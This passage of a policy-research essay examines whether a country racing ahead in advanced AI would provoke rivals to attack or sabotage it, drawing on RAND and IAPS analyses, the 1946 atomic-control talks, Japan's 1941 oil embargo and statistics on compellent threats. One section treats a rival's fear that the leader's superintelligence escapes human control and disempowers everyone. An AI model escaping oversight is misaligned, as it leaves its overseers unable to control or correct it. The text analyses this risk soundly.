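RAND published a later version as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes it at some length in *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025). The RAND researchers consider the expected shift in power, how well different preventive measures would work, what a state would lose by taking them, and whether conflict with the stronger state looks inevitable. They include the stronger state "making excessive coercive demands" under conflict, so they count the prospect of dictated terms, as well as invasion, as a reason for a rival to attack.

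They also find that the danger is greatest when leaders expect explosive growth, rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever is first. Katzke and Futerman start from nearly the same assumptions. The two papers agree about what a government with those beliefs might do. One gives a low estimate of the danger and the other is alarmed partly because they differ on how likely such beliefs are. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, as Clark notes, countries that are behind may feel they have time to catch up.

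Oscar Delaney of IAPS put numbers on the argument for MAIM by splitting it into three claims:

- China will expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless (about 70 per cent likely).
- If so, China will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (about 60 per cent).
- If both are true, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60 per cent).

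Multiplying the three gives Delaney's overall figure of about 25 per cent. The first two claims together imply a 42 per cent chance that Chinese attacks cause a serious delay. That includes a chance of about 17 per cent that the attacks cause the delay but the United States does not back down, the outcome in which war looks most likely. These figures are one researcher's guesses, and the attacks he considers include hacking and deniable sabotage as well as missiles. They are compatible with Burdette and Demelash's finding that open war is unlikely.

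### Whether the rival would see the shift coming

Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because nobody has seen one. A government that doesn't believe in the danger won't go to war over it. They expect this to change if the leader's AI systems are visibly and rapidly improving one another.

Delaney thinks China would probably notice in time. He expects AI-run research to take months or years to produce an overwhelming lead, which is slow enough for spies to follow, though an unexpected breakthrough in algorithms could still surprise them. But even a government that read every internal memo at an American laboratory could misjudge how a system will affect the balance of power, because espionage shows only what the system can do today.

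The rival also has to decide which development would justify an attack. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND raised this problem in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), soon after the MAIM paper appeared. In Mazarr's later summary of their criticism, there is no obvious threshold, and intelligence about the leader's progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify starting a war. The leader could take advantage of this by expanding its data centres and training runs a little at a time, so that no single step looked worth fighting over.

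Delaney's survey of the debate includes two replies that explain how a vague threat might deter the leader. The first is that the possibility of a NATO country shooting down one of its aircraft restrains Russia, even though Russia doesn't know exactly which intrusion would provoke this. The second is that a rival can start with small acts of sabotage to show the leader what it won't tolerate. These replies are less help to officials in Beijing, who would still have to choose a particular week to attack, even though waiting another month would probably give them better evidence.

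### Whether it could still act in time

As the leader advances, its rival gets better evidence of what the leader is building but has less chance of stopping it. An attack on a half-built data centre might set the project back years, but at that stage the rival can't tell the building from one meant for office software. By the time the rival can see that the leader's AI is designing its own successors, that AI may also be finding the rival's hackers and strengthening the leader's defences.

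Katzke and Futerman expect that if the leader pulls ahead gradually, the rival could see that it was losing and intervene long before the leader won. But the rival is also most likely to narrow a gradual lead by other means. A sudden leap would be harder to match, but it would also leave the rival less time to attack. The risk of an attack therefore seems highest at intermediate speeds, when the shift is too fast for the rival to match but slow enough for it to see coming.

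Governments are also slow to act. Delaney notes that physical attacks on another country's civilian AI projects are far outside normal international conduct, and that China would have to rethink much of its foreign and military policy before attacking. A government that hadn't prepared could spend much of a six-month warning arguing about whether the warning was real, although strategic ideas can change quickly, as they did after 1945. If a war over Taiwan had already begun, there would be much less hesitation.

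### Whether the damage would last

Mazarr doubts that China or the United States could do enough damage. He writes that neither can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Delaney's survey includes the contrary view that computing power is very concentrated and fairly easy to sabotage. Both could be right, depending on how the leader builds its AI. The rival would have few targets if the most advanced systems need a few enormous sites, but impractically many if developers can spread training across ordinary data centres.

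RAND's paper on preventive attack, which Clark quotes, recommends "dispersed, hardened, and redundant data centers" for this reason. But Katzke and Futerman point out that the strict secrecy needed to stop spies would concentrate a project in fewer places, where a single attack could do more harm.

Even a successful attack would leave the leader with its engineers, their knowledge, copies of its models and most of its factories. The attack would delay the leader, and how much that helps the rival depends on how fast the rival can move while the leader rebuilds. Suppose the leader is 24 months ahead and an attack halts it for 18 months. If the rival advances at the leader's normal pace, the gap shrinks to six months and stays there. But if export controls hold the rival to a third of that pace, it makes only six months of progress while the leader is stopped. The gap shrinks to 18 months,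 then grows back to 24 in the nine months after the leader resumes work.

A cut-off rival therefore has the strongest motive to attack but gains the least from a single success. It would have to keep attacking an opponent that now expected it. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI because it can't compete in any other way. For the same reason, Russia would gain little from delaying American AI. A delay could still help if the rival used it to secure its nuclear forces or to negotiate.

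### Whether it could bear the retaliation

China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war to stop the other from doing something ostensibly harmless. In support, they cite a 2025 essay by Delaney and Peter Wildeford, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and Delaney's later figure of 25 per cent is consistent with that title. He thinks China could reasonably fear fierce retaliation, especially if it attacked American soil or if the United States had publicly promised to retaliate. AI data centres also serve the wider economy and the armed forces, so an attack meant only to slow a research project might look like the start of a general war.

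Rendall and colleagues, however, note that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. They think a state might do so again rather than let an opponent gain a decisive strategic advantage. The crisis shows that a government will take a terrible risk to prevent a future change in the balance of power. But American leaders had photographs of the missiles, the United States was the stronger side, and President Kennedy chose a naval blockade over bombing the sites. A weaker state that attacked data centres because of what they might later produce would be taking more drastic action with poorer evidence.

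In the worked example, the less likely an attack is to stop the leader, the lower the risk of escalation the rival will accept. Suppose the rival loses 0.05 if the attack stays limited and 1, the value of everything in dispute, if it escalates to nuclear war. With a 40 per cent chance of stopping the leader for good, the rival attacks if it puts the risk of escalation below about 26 per cent. That threshold falls to about 16 per cent if the chance of success is 30 per cent, and to about 5 per cent if it is 20 per cent.

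A rival that isn't sure what it is seeing, has only a few months to act and expects the leader to rebuild will accept very little risk of nuclear war. These estimates suggest that an open attack on a nuclear-armed leader is unlikely, though a panicked government might misjudge all of them at once.

### Sabotage and theft instead of war

Most of these difficulties are smaller for covert action. Hacking is already a normal part of relations between the two countries, a government can deny it, and a failed operation need not start a war. IAPS considers cyberattacks the most likely form of Chinese action and expects the likelihood to fall steeply as the methods become more violent.

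China could also sabotage an American system without destroying anything, by giving it hidden faults or merely claiming to have done so. The United States might then be unable to trust the system with military work until engineers had checked it, and Delaney thinks this would make a decisive advantage harder to obtain. False claims are easy to make, but the leader would soon learn to discount a rival's claims if it made too many.

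Theft could serve the rival better than sabotage, because it narrows the gap by improving the rival's own AI. If China could keep stealing the weights of the best American models, it might follow closely enough that the United States never gained an overwhelming lead, and China would have no need to attack. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race achieves little if the leader's security is poor, because the rival keeps pace, but that excellent security removes the rival's peaceful alternative and may lead it to use force.

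Stealing the leader's model is less useful to a rival cut off from chips, because the model still needs chips to run on. Delaney notes that China might have the same models as the United States and still be unable to compete, since it would have far less computing power to run and improve them. Export controls on chips therefore also reduce the value of theft, which pushes the rival back towards sabotage, since that needs much less hardware.

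The rival can't easily steal from a project and sabotage it at the same time. Sabotage destroys what the rival could have stolen, and if the leader discovers an operation, it tightens security and expels the spies who were reporting on its progress. A rival will probably prefer to keep watching and copying while it expects to catch up, but it has less to lose from sabotage once it has given up on that.

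Secrecy also creates a risk of misplaced blame. If a power failure stopped an important training run during a crisis, American officials might blame China for an accident, or for something Russia had done. Sabotage is more likely than war because it costs less, but repeated sabotage could lead to a war that neither the United States nor China had planned.

### The fear that the leader will lose control

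Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a rival might attack because it fears the leader will lose control of its AI and endanger everyone, not only because it fears how the leader would use its power. They warn that officials in a close race might accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control rather than fall behind. A rival government would share that risk without having agreed to it. IAPS also points out that an American superintelligence that escaped control could disempower China as thoroughly as an American government could.

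The two fears together can lead a rival to attack when neither would alone. In the earlier example based on Patell and Guest's formula, the rival attacked once it put the chance of losing its independence above 10 per cent. Suppose it sees a 5 per cent chance that the leader will turn on it and an 8 per cent chance that the leader will lose control. Each is below the threshold, but if the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95 × 0.92, or about 12.6 per cent.

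This motive also limits what the leader's offer can achieve. Even if Beijing completely believed a guarantee of noninterference, the guarantee wouldn't protect it from an AI that ignored the American government, and neither would deposits or shared wealth. The rival would want evidence that the leader's safety work was succeeding, or a slower pace until it did. Such evidence may be easier to agree on than limits on power, because the leader's own citizens need it too. But a rival that was itself neglecting safety would have trouble persuading anyone that it had attacked for this reason.

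### Whether threatening sabotage gets better terms

Rendall and colleagues complain that Aschenbrenner seemed to assume that the United States could build superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and then intimidate Beijing or overthrow its government without unacceptable losses. This is a little unfair, since he warned about first strikes. But he does write as if the leader would choose the terms, even though a rival able to disrupt the leader's work would have some bargaining power.

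How much the rival could get from the leader for holding back depends on the damage it could do. In the earlier calculation, secret sabotage with a one-in-five chance of success was worth 0.025 more to the rival than waiting. The leader would lose 0.2 × 0.225 = 0.045 on average, and would also have to make repairs. Both could therefore gain from a deal in which the leader gave up between about 3 and 5 per cent of the later value and the rival left its data centres alone. That share is far less than the sixth the rival needed before it would give up a promising war.

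A threat of sabotage has the same weakness as every other early threat, because the leader would still have to keep its word after the shift in power, when the rival's hackers might no longer be able to get in. The rival should therefore use the threat to obtain things that take effect at once, such as inspectors in data centres or a limit on the next training run. Hendrycks and colleagues also see the threat as leverage for inspections. If the inspections worked, the result would be a negotiated limit on both sides rather than terms that one side dictated.

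The United States may refuse to bargain on this basis. It may not believe the threat, since IAPS observes that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little. Politicians may also think that giving way to sabotage looks weak, even if they would have accepted the same limits for safety reasons. Mazarr expects that the threat would not deter AI progress.

The leader's preparations would depend on which outcome it wanted. Delaney suggests that a government that favours MAIM should put data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and should stop short of the strictest cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what it is doing. A government that preferred to win the race should harden its sites, spread out its training and promise severe retaliation. It should also try to convince China that the leader doesn't intend to crush it, because hardening the sites without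 that reassurance would look like preparation to do so.

China's threat would be more persuasive if China also offered to limit its own AI. Delaney expects that China would probably accept such limits if it were worried enough to sabotage American projects, and that sabotaging them while racing ahead with its own would provoke the United States into escalating. China has advanced AI projects that it could agree to slow down, but Russia could promise little beyond ending its sabotage.

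## Two historical cases: the American atomic monopoly and Japan in 1941

Governments faced versions of this problem before AI. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, and in 1946 it offered the Soviet Union terms for putting the technology under international control. The Soviet Union refused and went on building its own bomb. When the United States cut off Japan's oil in 1941 and set conditions for restoring the supply, Japan refused them and attacked the United States.

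### The offer of 1946

James Byrnes, the American secretary of state, first took a hard line with Moscow. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), he turned to international control after realising that the bomb wasn't helping him in negotiations. In January 1946 he set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to draft a plan. The committee's consultants, who included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, published their plan that March as *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946). It became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report, after Acheson and the consultants' chairman, David Lilienthal.

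The consultants thought inspectors alone couldn't stop a country from secretly diverting uranium into bombs. They wanted an international Atomic Development Authority to own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make material for weapons. Any such plant under national control would then be a violation, so nobody would have to prove what it was for. Countries could still run nuclear power stations on "denatured" fuel, which experts wrongly believed was unusable in weapons.

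The Authority would spread its plants around the world. If the agreement collapsed, each side would have some of them on its own soil, so the Soviet Union would keep something of value even if Washington broke its word.

The order of the steps favoured the United States. Oppenheimer and his fellow consultants acknowledged that any knowledge the United States shared could speed up a rival's bomb project, so it would release that knowledge gradually. It would hand over its bombs only at the end, and the consultants set no date for it to stop making new ones.

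President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom conservatives in Congress trusted, to present the American proposal to the United Nations (UN). Baruch made the terms harsher and presented them on 14 June 1946. Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied with a rival proposal.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs dangerous plants | The Authority, which also owns all mines | The Authority, with more mining and refining left to private companies | National governments |
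| When the United States gives up its bombs | At the end of a staged handover | Once controls and punishments are working | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Who punishes violators | Left open | The UN, with no great-power veto | Each country, under its own laws |

Under Baruch's plan, Moscow would have had to reveal its uranium deposits at the start, accept foreign managers in its nuclear industry and give up its UN Security Council veto over punishments for violations, which might include atomic attack. In Atomic Archive's text of his speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch promised that the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and share its know-how, but only after the whole system was in "effective operation". He argued that a country giving up a winning weapon needed "more than words to reassure it". He meant the United States, but the Soviet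 Union had at least as much reason to want such reassurance, since it would have to stop work on the bomb before it had one.

Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, compared the negotiation to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. Baruch wanted the Soviets to reveal both before the United States decided whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because Washington could have collected the information and then walked away with little to lose.

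Baruch and Gromyko spent much of the summer of 1946 arguing about the Security Council veto. Wallace and Acheson both thought this missed the point, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to fight it, and no voting rule could settle that. In August, the Ashburton Guardian's *Atomic Energy Control* (1946) reported Gromyko's complaint that no country had the right to say "either accept our plan or we will refuse to conclude the convention".

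Neither government was negotiating entirely in earnest. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. By the middle of 1946, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, the Truman administration had lost any hope of international control and was talking mainly for propaganda. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway describes cables from that autumn in which the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, persuaded Stalin to accept international inspection in principle. Molotov worried that opposing it made the Soviet Union look bad. Holloway doesn't take this as a sign that either man thought an agreement possible or even desirable.

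In the final vote of the UN's atomic energy commission that December, ten members approved Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Moscow could still veto the plan in the Security Council, which left it "a dead letter by early 1947", in the words of the US Energy Department's Office of Scientific and Technical Information. Gromyko said 40 years later that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb and knew Truman wouldn't give up his.

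The failure of the Baruch Plan is therefore poor evidence of how Moscow would have answered a generous offer. But such an offer would still have faced what Zaidi and Dafoe consider a fundamental obstacle. Inspections thorough enough to convince Washington that the Soviet Union had no secret bomb project would also have revealed the locations of its nuclear plants, leaving them exposed to American bombing.

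### Russell's proposal

The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the West to force a decision on atomic weapons. He argued that the Soviet Union would soon have atomic bombs and that a war between two atomic powers would be far worse than either world war. He thought only a world authority with overwhelming force could prevent such a war. The Spectator (1947) reports that he dismissed resolutions outlawing the bomb as futile. He liked the Acheson–Lilienthal scheme, but thought it could not stop countries from making bombs once a war had begun.

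He therefore proposed that the countries that favoured international control form an alliance and threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it joined and admitted inspectors. In an October 1945 article, he predicted that Moscow might hesitate and then agree. If it didn't, he wrote, "a *casus belli* would not be difficult to find". The threat had to come early, while only one side had the bomb and the alliance could still win fairly quickly.

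Some of Russell's biographers have accused him of advocating preventive war. Blitz (2002), in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, defends him, arguing that he never called for an immediate, unconditional attack. In Blitz's reading, Russell hoped the threat of war would make war unnecessary, and dropped it once both sides were committed to the arms race. Blitz contrasts him with Albert Einstein, who also wanted a world government but would have invited the Soviet Union to join, gone ahead without it if it refused, and let it join later.

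By May 1948 Russell was more pessimistic in private, writing to Walter Marseille that he did not think the Russians would yield without war (Russell, 1948). He expected them to overrun Western Europe in that war and send most of its educated people to labour camps. He still thought the war would be worth fighting "even at such a price", though he hoped the West could wait until it could defend its lines in Germany and Italy. Blitz is right that Russell's proposal was conditional, but this matters less if Russell expected the Russians to refuse.

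The letter also shows that an ultimatum can be badly timed. Military strategists had told Russell that in a few years the West would be in a better position and the Soviet Union would still have no atomic bombs, but the Soviet Union tested one less than 16 months after the letter.

### Why Washington issued no ultimatum

Others held views similar to Russell's. Several American generals favoured using force before the Soviet Union got the bomb. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot published a proposal very close to a dictated settlement. He wanted Washington to tell Moscow to accept the Baruch Plan or face atomic attacks on its nuclear facilities.

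The United States was much less able to carry out such a threat than its monopoly suggested. Zaidi and Dafoe put its stockpile at 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948, and it had trouble assembling and delivering even those. American planners also had little idea where to drop them, because Soviet nuclear plants were widely scattered and there was hardly any intelligence on them.

The Soviet Union could threaten Western Europe. It had cut its army after the war but kept 175 divisions. The Western powers had about 375,000 occupation troops in Germany and Austria and another 400,000 soldiers elsewhere in Western Europe outside Britain. American planners expected a general war to begin with the Soviet Union occupying Europe and parts of Asia for at least a year. They thought millions of Soviet citizens would die, along with hundreds of thousands, if not millions, of people in allied countries.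 The 13 bombs could not have prevented any of this. In the bargaining model's terms, a war would have done the United States far too much harm, even though it was the leader and would probably have won.

Many American officials also saw no need to hurry. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw wartime science, estimated in 1944 that the American and British lead would last "no more than three or four years", as Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* records. They were roughly right, but few in government agreed. A joke in wartime Washington was that the Russians could not deliver a bomb in a suitcase because they didn't know how to make a suitcase. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, believed the Soviet Union lacked good uranium and the industry to process what it had. One war plan assumed the monopoly would probably last until 1956.

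This overconfidence probably helped keep the peace, since officials who expected the monopoly to last had little reason to risk a war to protect it. Zaidi and Dafoe think a preventive strike could have become a realistic option if the United States had had more alarming intelligence about the Soviet programme and known more about where its plants were. The American public was also tired of war and wanted its soldiers home. Many officials believed they could contain the Soviet Union through alliances and economic aid, and some thought an unprovoked attack was contrary to American principles.

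### Why Stalin neither yielded nor attacked

No American government ever put Russell's or Eliot's choice to Stalin, so nobody knows how he would have answered. He did face milder pressure from an opponent with a weapon he lacked, and he made no important concession over his own atomic programme. He doesn't appear to have been very afraid of the bomb or of an arms race. He thought he could catch up, and that a large conventional army would make up for much of the difference in the meantime.

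Spies had also passed him information from the Manhattan Project, and the American government published a semi-technical history of the project in August 1945. Groves had approved the history, believing it would be of little use to Moscow. The Soviet secret police had 30,000 copies printed in Russian, and the book helped Soviet engineers who were struggling with their first reactor and with separating uranium.

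Attacking would have gained Stalin very little. His army could reach the English Channel, but his aircraft could not destroy the plants in Tennessee and Washington State that made American bomb material. An invasion of Western Europe would have started the war in which the United States was most likely to use its bombs. Waiting was much less dangerous and brought him closer every month to having his own bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, when the American stockpile had passed 100 bombs.

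Having the only atomic bombs therefore did not give the United States a decisive strategic advantage. It might have gained one if it had built several hundred bombs and the means to deliver them before the Soviet Union could respond. Aschenbrenner in effect forecasts that the leader in AI would escape this limit, since he expects it to have robot factories and very rapid military research.

### Japan loses its oil

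Japan had been at war in China since 1937, and its navy, its aircraft and much of its industry ran on imported oil. The Takshashila Institution's *US-Dutch oil embargo and Pearl Harbor* (2025) estimates that Japan got half of its crude from the United States and a quarter from the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia. Other estimates put the American share as high as 80 per cent.

In July 1941, Japan moved troops into southern Indochina, within reach of Malaya and the Dutch oilfields. The United States had already restricted sales of scrap iron and aviation fuel to Japan, and on 26 July Roosevelt froze Japanese assets. About a week later, according to the Foundation for Economic Education, a free-market advocacy group, he stopped the remaining oil sales, and the British and Dutch imposed their own embargoes.

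Accounts differ on how deliberate the total embargo was. The Globalist's *The Day That Lives in Infamy* traces it to Dean Acheson, who later led the work on atomic control. In this account, Roosevelt found the embargo in place when he returned to Washington and let it stand, apparently because he feared looking like an appeaser. Lehmann (2009), a political scientist, argues that the embargo was purposeful. He traces Japan's dependence on American oil to US policy towards Britain and the Netherlands after the First World War, and finds that Washington used that dependence to serve its wider strategy.

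Japanese leaders could not know which account was right, and it made little difference to them. They expected their fuel oil to run out in about two years, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's summary of a study by the defence analyst Jeffrey Record. The United States was also expanding its fleet by about 70 per cent under a plan Congress had approved in July 1940, and Japan had no hope of matching the expansion. Japan was therefore growing weaker as the United States grew stronger, and its naval planners could estimate how long they had.

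### Whether the Hull Note caused the attack

Japan's most senior ministers and military chiefs made the main decisions at Imperial Conferences, formal meetings held before the emperor. The dates of these conferences matter because one popular account blames Pearl Harbor on the terms that Cordell Hull, the American secretary of state, gave Japan's envoys on 26 November.

| Date in 1941 | Event |
|---|---|
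| 2 July | An Imperial Conference approves the move into southern Indochina, even at the risk of war with Britain and the United States |
| 26 July | Roosevelt freezes Japanese assets, and the oil embargo soon follows |
| 6 September | A second conference orders the armed forces to be ready by late October and sets a deadline for diplomacy |
| 5 November | A third conference chooses war in early December unless talks succeed by the end of November |
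| 20 November | Japan proposes a temporary truce in return for oil |
| 26 November | Hull rejects the truce and hands over his note, about a day after the Japanese carriers sail |
| 1 December | A fourth conference gives final approval for war |
| 7 December | Japan attacks Pearl Harbor |

Hull wanted Japan to withdraw all its forces from China and Indochina and to recognise only the Chinese Nationalist government. In return, the United States would release Japanese assets and negotiate a trade agreement. The note contained no deadline or threat of force. The State Department's *Outline of Proposed Basis for Agreement Between the United States and Japan* (1941) is headed "tentative and without commitment", and Hull presented it as an attempt to bridge the gap between earlier drafts. According to the State Department's memorandum of the meeting (1941), the Japanese envoy Saburo Kurusu asked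 whether this was the American reply to the truce proposal. The Japanese government treated the note as an ultimatum.

Hull's note probably removed a chance of delay, and perhaps of peace, but it cannot have given Japan the motive for a war that the government had conditionally chosen three weeks earlier. The navy had secretly practised the attack through the summer and autumn. But the carriers had orders to turn back if the talks succeeded, so a different American answer could still have stopped them. Hull had considered offering a three-month truce with a limited supply of oil, but dropped the idea after China objected and Britain expressed doubts. A truce would have pushed any attack into the spring. By then the German army had failed to take Moscow, and Japan's leaders might have been less sure of being on the winning side.

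The terms had already done more damage in October. By then Japanese leaders knew that Washington wanted their troops out of China. Prime Minister Fumimaro Konoe was willing to look for a compromise, but his army minister, Hideki Tojo, refused. Tojo argued that if Japan gave way, it would lose the gains of the war in China and then endanger its hold on Manchuria and Korea. Konoe resigned, and Tojo replaced him. Like the Finns in 1939, Tojo expected one concession to make the next demand harder to resist.

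Without the embargo, Japan could have kept ignoring American demands about China, as it had for four years. If the United States had offered no terms for lifting the embargo, Japan could have replaced the lost oil only by seizing some. The terms gave it another option, but its leaders thought accepting them would be worse than a war they knew they might lose. A less demanding offer, such as oil in exchange for leaving Indochina, might have prevented the attack. It would also have left Japan free to continue its war in China, which Roosevelt had good reasons not to supply.

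Record calls Japan a "serial aggressor state" that caused its own downfall, but he also accuses the United States of a "grievous miscalculation". Washington expected sanctions, a fleet at Pearl Harbor and bombers in the Philippines to deter Japan from moving south. In his view, the embargo made sense only as a way to weaken Japan before a war that was coming anyway.

### Loss of trade or the search for self-reliance

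In the political scientist Dale Copeland's general theory of such cases, trade can encourage either peace or war, depending on what a government expects of future trade. A country that expects to keep buying what it needs has reason to stay at peace, and one that expects to lose its supplies has reason to fight before the loss weakens it. An H-Diplo roundtable on his book *Economic Interdependence and War* sets this theory between two older views. Liberals expect trade to encourage peace because war would interrupt it, while realists expect dependence to encourage war because a dependent country feels vulnerable.

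Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country gains 10 a year from open trade but would lose 30 if trade were cut off, because its factories and ships depend on the imports. If it thinks trade will stay open with probability *q*, peace is worth 10*q* − 30(1 − *q*), which is negative whenever *q* is below 75 per cent. Such a country can be trading heavily today and already expect to lose from peace. An embargo pushes *q* close to zero, and an offer to lift it raises *q* again only if the country believes that trade will stay open. This is the same commitment problem, but over oil instead of military power, because Japan would still have depended on American oil after its army had left China.

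The historian Michael Barnhart starts earlier, with Japan's pursuit of self-reliance, which he discusses in ChinaTalk's *What the Lead Up to Pearl Harbor Says About US-China Relations Today* and in his 1987 book *Japan Prepares for Total War*. Japanese army officers had concluded from Germany's defeat in 1918 that a country without its own raw materials could not win a long war, so they set out to acquire an empire that could supply them. The resulting war in China used up so much fuel and steel that it made Japan more dependent on the United States, and it turned the United States against Japan.

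Barnhart and Copeland would give different advice to a government considering sanctions. If Copeland is right, a credible promise of steady trade could have kept Japan at peace. On Barnhart's account, the officers would have accepted the trade but kept trying to end Japan's dependence on foreign suppliers, which was what they objected to.

The timing gives both Barnhart and Copeland some support. Japan seized Manchuria in 1931 and invaded China in 1937 while American oil was still arriving, which fits Barnhart's account better, although Copeland can point to the tariffs that had closed many export markets during the Depression. Japan attacked the United States only after the oil had stopped, as Copeland's theory predicts. The search for self-reliance seems to better explain how Japan got into its position in 1941, while the loss of trade better explains why it attacked when it did.

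### Why one country built and the other attacked

In both cases, the weaker government expected compliance to leave it worse off and less able to resist later demands. Stalin would have admitted foreign inspectors to a closed country, shown the United States what to bomb, and put his nuclear industry under an agency that his advisers expected the United States to control. Japan would have given up most of what it had fought for since 1937 in exchange for oil that Washington could cut off again. The terms help explain why both countries refused, but not why only Japan attacked.

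The two cases differ most in what each country could expect from waiting. The worst of the shift in power against the Soviet Union had come suddenly in 1945, before it could react. After that, the American stockpile grew slowly, and Stalin expected the Soviet Union to get the bomb too. Japan, however, used up oil it couldn't replace with each month it waited, so if its leaders were ever going to fight, they had good reason to do it in 1941.

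This difference depended on whether the weaker side could get what it needed by other means. The United States tried to buy up the world's best uranium and keep its methods secret, but the Soviet Union found enough ore, had able physicists and stole some of the methods. Japan tried to make synthetic oil from coal but never produced nearly enough. A restriction gives a rival a reason to work harder if the rival can get around it, and may give it a reason to attack if it can't. Whether chip controls are closer to the uranium policy or to the oil embargo depends on whether rivals can now get enough chips by other means.

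Japan's army could also reach something worth seizing, the Dutch oilfields, and the attack on Pearl Harbor was meant to keep the American fleet away while Japan took them. Japan could not reach American shipyards or oil wells, so it could not stop the growth in American power that it feared. Its leaders hoped that the United States would tire of the war and settle. The Soviet Union could also have seized territory, but taking Western Europe would not have given it a bomb or removed the American ones.

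A rival cut off from a resource it needs for AI might therefore consider two kinds of attack. It could try to destroy the leader's ability to pull ahead, which neither Japan nor the Soviet Union was in a position to do, or it could seize the resource, as Japan did with oil. Seizure works only if the resource survives the fighting. Oil wells are fairly easy to repair, but a chip factory needs foreign parts, software and engineers to keep running, so a government that captured one might gain very little.

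### The limits of two cases

The Soviet Union and Japan differed in their prospects, their alternatives and their reach. We can't tell from two cases which difference mattered most, or whether only Japan attacked for some other reason, such as how the two countries were governed. Stalin controlled Soviet policy almost alone and was cautious about fighting a stronger country. In Japan the army and navy competed for resources, and either could bring down a cabinet. A Japanese government with firmer control over its officers might have accepted a compromise under the same embargo.

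The choice of cases also reflects hindsight. Japan's case is well known because Japan attacked, so people looking for a warning about embargoes find it first. Western countries restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc for four decades during the Cold War without provoking an attack, but few people cite that case. To estimate how often a cut-off country attacks, one would also have to count the countries that put up with the restrictions, gave in or found another supplier.

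Zaidi and Dafoe likewise treat the atomic case as a single observation that one large shock could have changed, and they suggest studying how officials reasoned instead of relying on the outcome. Stalin might have died in 1945 and left a more accommodating successor, or American spies might have discovered how close he was to a bomb. Historians also know much more about American decisions than Soviet ones, so there is less evidence for why Stalin held back than for why Truman did.

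Atomic bombs are also an imperfect guide to AI. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that once a country can reliably retaliate, more bombs add little to its strength, but nobody has identified a similar point for AI. The Soviet Union needed only a reliable ability to retaliate to be safe, even though the United States stayed ahead. If AI has no such point, a rival that patiently built its own systems, as Stalin did with the bomb, might remain in danger as long as it was behind.

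## Statistics, survey experiments and war games on coercion

Two historical cases are too few to show how often weaker countries give in to threats, or what makes them more likely to. Political scientists have studied both questions by counting threats made over most of the twentieth century and by running experiments in which volunteers imagine their country facing demands from another.

### Sechser's record of threats

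*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (2011), by the political scientist Todd Sechser, lists 210 threats. In each, one state (the challenger) demanded that another (the target) change something and threatened to use force if it refused. The demand had to be explicit, because a target may fail to meet a vague one only because it misunderstood it. Sechser left out threats made during a war, threats against rebels, and demands that the target merely accept the loss of something the challenger had already seized.

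A demand that China admit inspectors to its data centres, backed by a threat of force, would fit these rules. The Hull Note and the Baruch Plan would be excluded because neither carried such a threat, and so would an offer that relied only on withholding chips or medicines.

Sechser recorded whether the target complied fully, partly or not at all, and counted only full compliance as a success. A threat counts as a failure if the challenger then took what it wanted by force, as the American-led coalition did in Kuwait in 1991. A threat that got the challenger half of what it demanded also counts as a failure, even if the challenger would have settled for half.

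| Threats | Number | Target complied fully |
|---|---|---|
| All | 210 | 41.4% |
| Challenger spent more on its military than the target | 163 | 36.2% |
| Challenger spent less | 47 | 59.6% |
| Challenger had nuclear weapons and the target had none | 33 | 18.2% |
| Challenger had no such advantage | 177 | 45.8% |
| Challenger mobilised troops or made a show of force | 162 | 50.0% |
| Challenger did neither | 48 | 12.5% |
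| Challenger was a democracy | 65 | 40.0% |
| Challenger was not a democracy | 145 | 42.1% |

Challengers that outspent their targets succeeded 23 percentage points less often than those that didn't, and challengers with a nuclear advantage succeeded 28 points less often than those without one. Sechser warns that simple comparisons like these can't replace models that weigh several influences at once. The nuclear comparison also depends on only 33 cases with a nuclear advantage, and nine more successes among them would have erased the gap. The threats aren't independent of one another either. Japan appears as a challenger 28 times, largely because of its campaigns in the 1930s, so one government's behavior in one decade substantially affects the totals.

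An American ultimatum to China would be unusual, because only 20 of the 242 pairs of challenger and target consist of two major powers. (There are more pairs than threats because some threats had several challengers.) Both countries have nuclear weapons, so the ultimatum would belong with the 177 threats in which the challenger had no nuclear advantage, and those succeeded fairly often.

The largest gap in the table is between challengers that moved troops and those that only talked. Moving troops may have made the threats more believable, or governments may have moved troops mainly when they were serious. A country that leads in AI might try to get the same effect by demonstrating a new weapon, despite the risks already described.

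Sechser's list includes only cases in which a country made a threat, so it omits any country that attacked because it expected an ultimatum the following year. The list can help show whether a leading country could get its terms accepted, but it contains almost no evidence on whether expecting those terms would provoke a rival to attack.

### Why stronger challengers fail more often

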